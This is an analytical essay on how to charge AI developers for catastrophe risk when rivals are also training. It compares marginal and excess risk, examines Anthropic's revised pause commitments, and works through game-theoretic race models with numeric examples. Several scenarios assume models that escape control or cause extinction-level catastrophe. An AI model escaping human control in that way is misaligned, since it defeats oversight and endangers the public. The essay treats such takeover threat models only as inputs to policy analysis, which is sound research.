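The second developer should pay about $310bn, although its model is no more capable than the first developer's. If its model replaces the first one and the number of copies doesn't rise, the second developer should pay nothing. The first developer would owe the same $310bn if it expanded its service to step 6 without training a new model.

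## What does one run change when rivals are training too?

The harm one run adds depends on what other developers do. If a rival is about to train an equally dangerous model anyway, stopping the run may prevent very little. In discussions of this problem, "marginal risk" has two meanings, which can lead to different charges.

### Added harm and excess over rivals

A corrective charge on a training run covers the harm the run adds, which is the expected harm with the run minus the expected harm without it. In a developer's safety policy, "marginal risk" can instead mean how much more dangerous a model is than what other developers already make possible.

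Suppose two developers each have a model with an independent 2% chance of escaping control and causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The probability of a catastrophe is 2% with one model and 3.96% with both, so the second model adds $196 billion of expected harm. Its excess risk over the first model is zero, however, because the two are equally dangerous.

The two measures agree if the danger comes from criminals who need only one model to plan an attack. If they can already use the first model freely, an equally capable second one adds almost no danger.

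### Anthropic's change to its pause commitment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a procedure for marginal risk analyses, which it defines as arguments that Anthropic's systems pose relatively less risk once one considers "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems".

If Anthropic thinks the industry is creating a high level of risk and uses this argument to justify going ahead, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'. It must also explain how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model is significantly dangerous in absolute terms, even if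 it adds little to total risk.

Anthropic's earlier commitment didn't depend on what competitors did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) describes a public promise, first made in 2023, not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* replaced that promise in February 2026.

Anthropic now commits to delaying development in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research:

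- If it has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case, it will match their level of safety, delaying its own work if necessary.

In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause but doesn't promise one.

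Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, reports a second reason. The old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had reached a capability threshold, because reaching one could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

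Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise it and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments, though he thinks breaking them openly is more honest than breaking them silently.

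### Small steps and many developers

The AI researcher David Krueger rejects marginal risk as a basis for AI policy. He compares AI developers to laboratories that work on dangerous viruses. If a laboratory's poor security creates a 1% chance of a pandemic each month, its conduct isn't acceptable just because another laboratory is equally careless.

A charge for added harm would lead to the same conclusion. If accidents at the two laboratories are independent, the second laboratory adds 0.99 percentage points to the monthly risk of an accident, almost as much as it would alone. It would be exempt only under a rule based on its excess over rivals.

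Krueger also argues that developers can make the marginal risk of each step as small as they like by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace. Suppose a policy allows any model that raises the annual probability of catastrophe by no more than half a percentage point above the most dangerous model already available. Four companies that each release a model every three months could raise the probability by eight points in a year without breaking the rule, because each release becomes the baseline for the next. A charge on added hazard would still cover all eight points, however small the steps.

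His other main objection is that the number of developers multiplies the danger. If ten companies each raise the risk by one percentage point a month, the total rises by ten points a month, although each company can describe its own contribution as small. He thinks that developers should cooperate to avoid building unacceptable systems and that judging each developer by its marginal risk makes this harder.

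Krueger then roughly calculated, too simply as it turned out, that with three to ten frontier developers, the marginal risk from one should be only three to ten times lower than the total. He doubted that such a reduction could make an unacceptable extinction risk acceptable.

### Three developers and two stable outcomes

One commenter replied with an example in which the marginal risk is much smaller. Each of three developers has an independent 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. The first such AI has a 10% chance of being safe, in which case it prevents later dangerous systems. If it is unsafe, there is a catastrophe.

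With one developer, the probability of catastrophe is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. A second raises it to 86.4%, and a third to 89.28%. The third adds 2.88 points, about 1/31 of the total, whereas an equal three-way share would be 29.76 points. The commenter called the scenario terrible and agreed that calculating marginal risk ignores the possibility of coordination. Krueger accepted the correction and added a footnote to his post.

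To see what a charge would do, suppose the catastrophe would cost other people $10 trillion and each developer expects to gain $1 trillion from training, whatever the others do.

| Developers training | Probability of catastrophe | Harm each adds, given the others ($bn) | Equal share of total harm ($bn) | Total gain minus total harm ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | | | 0 |
| 1 | 72% | 7,200 | 7,200 | −6,200 |
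| 2 | 86.4% | 1,440 | 4,320 | −6,640 |
| 3 | 89.28% | 288 | 2,976 | −5,928 |

Without a charge, all three developers train. A regulator could instead charge each developer exactly the harm it adds, given what the others are doing. If all three are training, each owes $288bn and keeps $712bn of its $1 trillion gain, so none wants to stop. If nobody is training, the first to start would owe $7.2 trillion for the same gain, so nobody starts.

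Both outcomes are stable. If only one developer trains, it loses money and stops. If two train, each owes $1,440bn and wants to stop, while the third could enter for $288bn. The charge makes it possible for everyone to stay out, but it doesn't get the developers to stop if they have already begun.

The charge is correct for each decision taken separately. If two developers are certain to continue, society gains $712bn when the third joins them, because the third's private gain exceeds the small harm it adds. But society would be $5,928bn better off if all three stopped. Each developer's charge assumes that the other two will continue, so none of the charges accounts for a joint decision to stop.

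The economists William Baumol and David Bradford described the general problem in *Detrimental Externalities and Non-Convexity of the Production Set* (1972). If an external harm is strong enough, the set of things an economy can produce may be non-convex, meaning that a mixture of two possible outcomes may be impossible. There can then be several outcomes that no small change would improve, and a tax equal to marginal harm may lead to the wrong one. For example, once smoke has driven every laundry out of a district, another smoky factory does little further harm, even though the district might be better off with many laundries and no factories.

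In the three-developer example, the curves for marginal harm and marginal value can cross more than once because each additional developer adds less harm than the one before. They cross only once when marginal harm rises, as it does in Weitzman's comparison of prices and limits, where both curves are straight lines.

The problem almost disappears if the risks are small and independent. If three developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the third adds 0.98 percentage points of risk, and an equal share of the total is 0.99. But Krueger notes in a footnote that developers use similar technology, so their risks are correlated. Suppose there is a 3% chance that their shared training method is unsafe, in which case any one run causes the catastrophe. The first run then adds $300bn of expected harm and the other two add nothing. If all three are training, each can correctly say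 it adds no risk, so each owes nothing. With private gains of $50bn each, they would go ahead, producing $150bn of gains and $300bn of expected harm.

### A careful developer among careless ones

Anthropic argues that one more developer adds little risk, and even that the world could be less safe if a careful developer stopped. In the commenter's example, suppose the third developer has a 50% chance of making its AI safe instead of 10%, and is as likely as the others to be first. Its participation lowers the probability of catastrophe from 86.4% to about 76.1%, so the correct charge is negative, a subsidy of about $1 trillion. Even a 19% chance of making its AI safe would lower the risk slightly.

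However, every developer can believe it is the careful one. If all three have a 10% chance but each thinks its own chance is 50%, each believes it should receive the subsidy, and the probability of catastrophe is still 89.28%. A regulator would need its own estimate of how careful each developer is. The calculation also assumes that adding a competitor doesn't make the others hurry, but Krueger lists such hurrying as a further danger of having more developers.

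The argument also depends on the word "unavoidably". Each company may be right that it can't prevent the others from training, but the three together could prevent all of it. A pause could also change what rivals do. In the original example, with three equally careless developers, a pause by one leaves society better off if the chance that the other two then pause as well is above about 11%. A regulator who assumes that rivals won't respond can therefore set the charge much too low.

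Anthropic's conditional commitments take competitors' behaviour into account, but they have two stable outcomes as well. Suppose every developer promised to match its competitors' safety if all of them could show that they had contained catastrophic risk. If all had shown this, each would have to maintain that standard, but if none had, the condition wouldn't apply and none would have to delay. Anthropic's commitment for when it has a clear lead is more useful because it applies when a developer could be the first to create the danger. In the example, the first developer to do so adds 72 of the 89 points.

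### Equal shares or a common rule

One remedy is to charge each developer an equal share of the total expected harm, which is the average cost per developer. With three developers training, each would owe $2,976bn for a gain of $1,000bn, so they would stop, and staying out would be the only stable outcome. This works better here than the marginal charge because the group pays for all the expected harm. Marginal charges would collect only $864bn of the $8,928bn.

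Equal shares have a clear justification when developers are alike. If the three started one after another, they would add $7,200bn, $1,440bn and $288bn to the total harm. Averaged over every possible starting order, each adds $2,976bn. Economists call this average the Shapley value. It also works for developers with different levels of risk, but the regulator then has to estimate the total harm from every combination of developers.

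An equal share is the wrong charge if the rivals can't be charged too. Suppose two of the developers are abroad and will train regardless. Charging the third $2,976bn would stop it, avoiding $288bn of harm but giving up $1 trillion of gain, so the marginal charge is right in that case. Equal shares can also prevent a good outcome. If each developer's gain were $3 trillion, all three training would bring a small net benefit, but the first to train would owe $7.2 trillion, so it might never start.

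A single rule for all three developers avoids both stable outcomes. If all three train, the total gain is $3,000bn and the total harm is $8,928bn, so the rule stops them all. As with any limit, the regulator has to estimate what training is worth to the developers, but a rough estimate is enough here because the harm is about three times the gain.

Raising the price of compute for everyone is a simpler policy, but it can make a race more dangerous. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study developers who divide compute between performance and safety. In their model,

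odds of avoiding a disaster = A × (safety compute)^α × performance^(−θ),

and performance rises with the compute spent on it to the power β. A is a constant, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. For identical developers, a higher price makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β.

Suppose α and β are both one half, so the condition is that θ exceeds 1. If θ is 2, doubling both kinds of compute lowers the odds of avoiding a disaster by 29%, and a higher price that makes developers use less compute improves safety. If θ is one half, the doubling raises the odds by 19%, and the higher price makes a disaster more likely because developers cut back on safety too. Jensen and colleagues fix the number of developers, so their model can't show whether a higher price would reduce an industry from three developers to none.

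### How much faster competing laboratories go

Gan estimates how much competition speeds up development in the 18-month scenario behind his hazard equation. Three laboratories each choose a constant share of compute for capability research. A catastrophe ruins all three. Otherwise, a laboratory that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

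A month's delay lowers the cumulative hazard but costs the laboratory something. Gan calculates the smallest reduction that would make the delay worthwhile:

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

With three laboratories (N), a monthly discount rate (r) of 0.25%, a the head-start benefit (κ) of 0.075, and a prize worth half the industry's value (π), a racing laboratory accepts a month's delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0075 + 0.075, or about 0.083.

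Under a common rule that maximises the laboratories' total payoff, a reduction of 0.25% is enough to justify waiting. They all wait together, so waiting doesn't change who wins, and the total payoff includes all the hazard instead of a third of it.

| What the laboratories take into account | Reduction needed to accept a month's delay | Length of the scenario (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
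|---|---|---|---|
| Racing: own share of the hazard, plus the prize | 8.3% | 18 | 75% |
| All the hazard their own research adds, plus the prize | 2.75% | 37 | 33% |
| Own share of the hazard, with no reward for speed | 0.75% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 69 | 6% |

The second row is closest to a marginal charge, since each laboratory counts all the hazard it adds. The risk falls by more than half but stays far above the level under a common rule, because a laboratory can still gain by taking the prize from its rivals. But the row includes only the laboratories' own losses. A charge that also covered everyone else's losses would slow the laboratories further, so 33% is not a forecast of what a full corrective charge would achieve.

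Gan chose κ so that racing laboratories would spend half their compute on capability research and finish in 18 months. The model is therefore a possible explanation for a race at that speed, not a forecast of how fast real companies will go. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a racing laboratory would accept a month's delay for a risk reduction of only 1.7%, and a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%. The 69 months also reflect only the laboratories' interests, leaving out the benefits of AI to customers and the harm to the public.

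The model partly supports Anthropic's case against pausing alone. If one laboratory slows to the pace of the common rule, the others reduce their research share from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction of 18 percentage points is meaningful, but it is only 27% of the reduction from binding all three laboratories. The rivals' response depends on the size of the prize, and with a smaller prize they might speed up if one laboratory slowed slightly.

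Requiring more safety research doesn't remove the reason to race either. Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September 2026, which provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed. If such audits led every laboratory to raise safety's share of compute from 5% to 25%, racing laboratories would put all their remaining compute into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to about 4%.

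### When companies restrain each other

The laboratories in Gan's model can't change their research shares in response to one another, so the model may overstate how hard voluntary restraint is. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time. Safety advances at a steady pace that is slower than the firms' top speed. If the more capable firm moves ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

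The firms race when the hazard is low and settle into what Fudenberg and Koh call pacing when it is high. In pacing, the leader may go some distance beyond the safe level, but it then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. At intermediate hazard levels, both racing and pacing are stable, as in the three-developer example under marginal charges.

Firms can gain from racing even when it is reckless from everyone else's point of view. Suppose profits grow by 10% a year if both race and by 5% if both keep pace with safety. Starting from the safe level, they earn more by racing forever unless the effective hazard is above 5% a year. At 4% they would still race, although the probability of disaster over ten years would be about 33%. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing becomes easier to sustain if firms bear some of society's losses. A corrective charge could therefore move an industry out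 of the range where only racing is stable, but the race can continue if the industry ends up in the middle range.

Faster progress in safety and more patient firms also make pacing more likely. Secrecy makes it less likely, because a firm that can hide its progress until deployment can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. When the same total resources are divided among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, which raises the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives. A per-run charge that ignored the number of competitors would miss this effect. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, commitment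 devices and limits on resources can help in some circumstances.

A rule that covers every developer in one country leaves foreign rivals free to continue. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds that a mutual pause between two countries can last as long as the monitoring needed to deter secret progress costs no more than either country gains from the agreement. Both countries racing is also a stable outcome. Computing capacity keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project could catch up faster each month, and deterring it takes more monitoring. In Gan's example, the agreement can hold for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement impossible from the start.

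A domestic limit can increase the danger worldwide if a rival country keeps racing. Gan finds that a monthly risk ceiling lowers the probability that the leading country causes a catastrophe but raises the global probability. The ceiling slows the leader mainly at high levels of capability, which gives the rival time to catch up when both have their most dangerous models.
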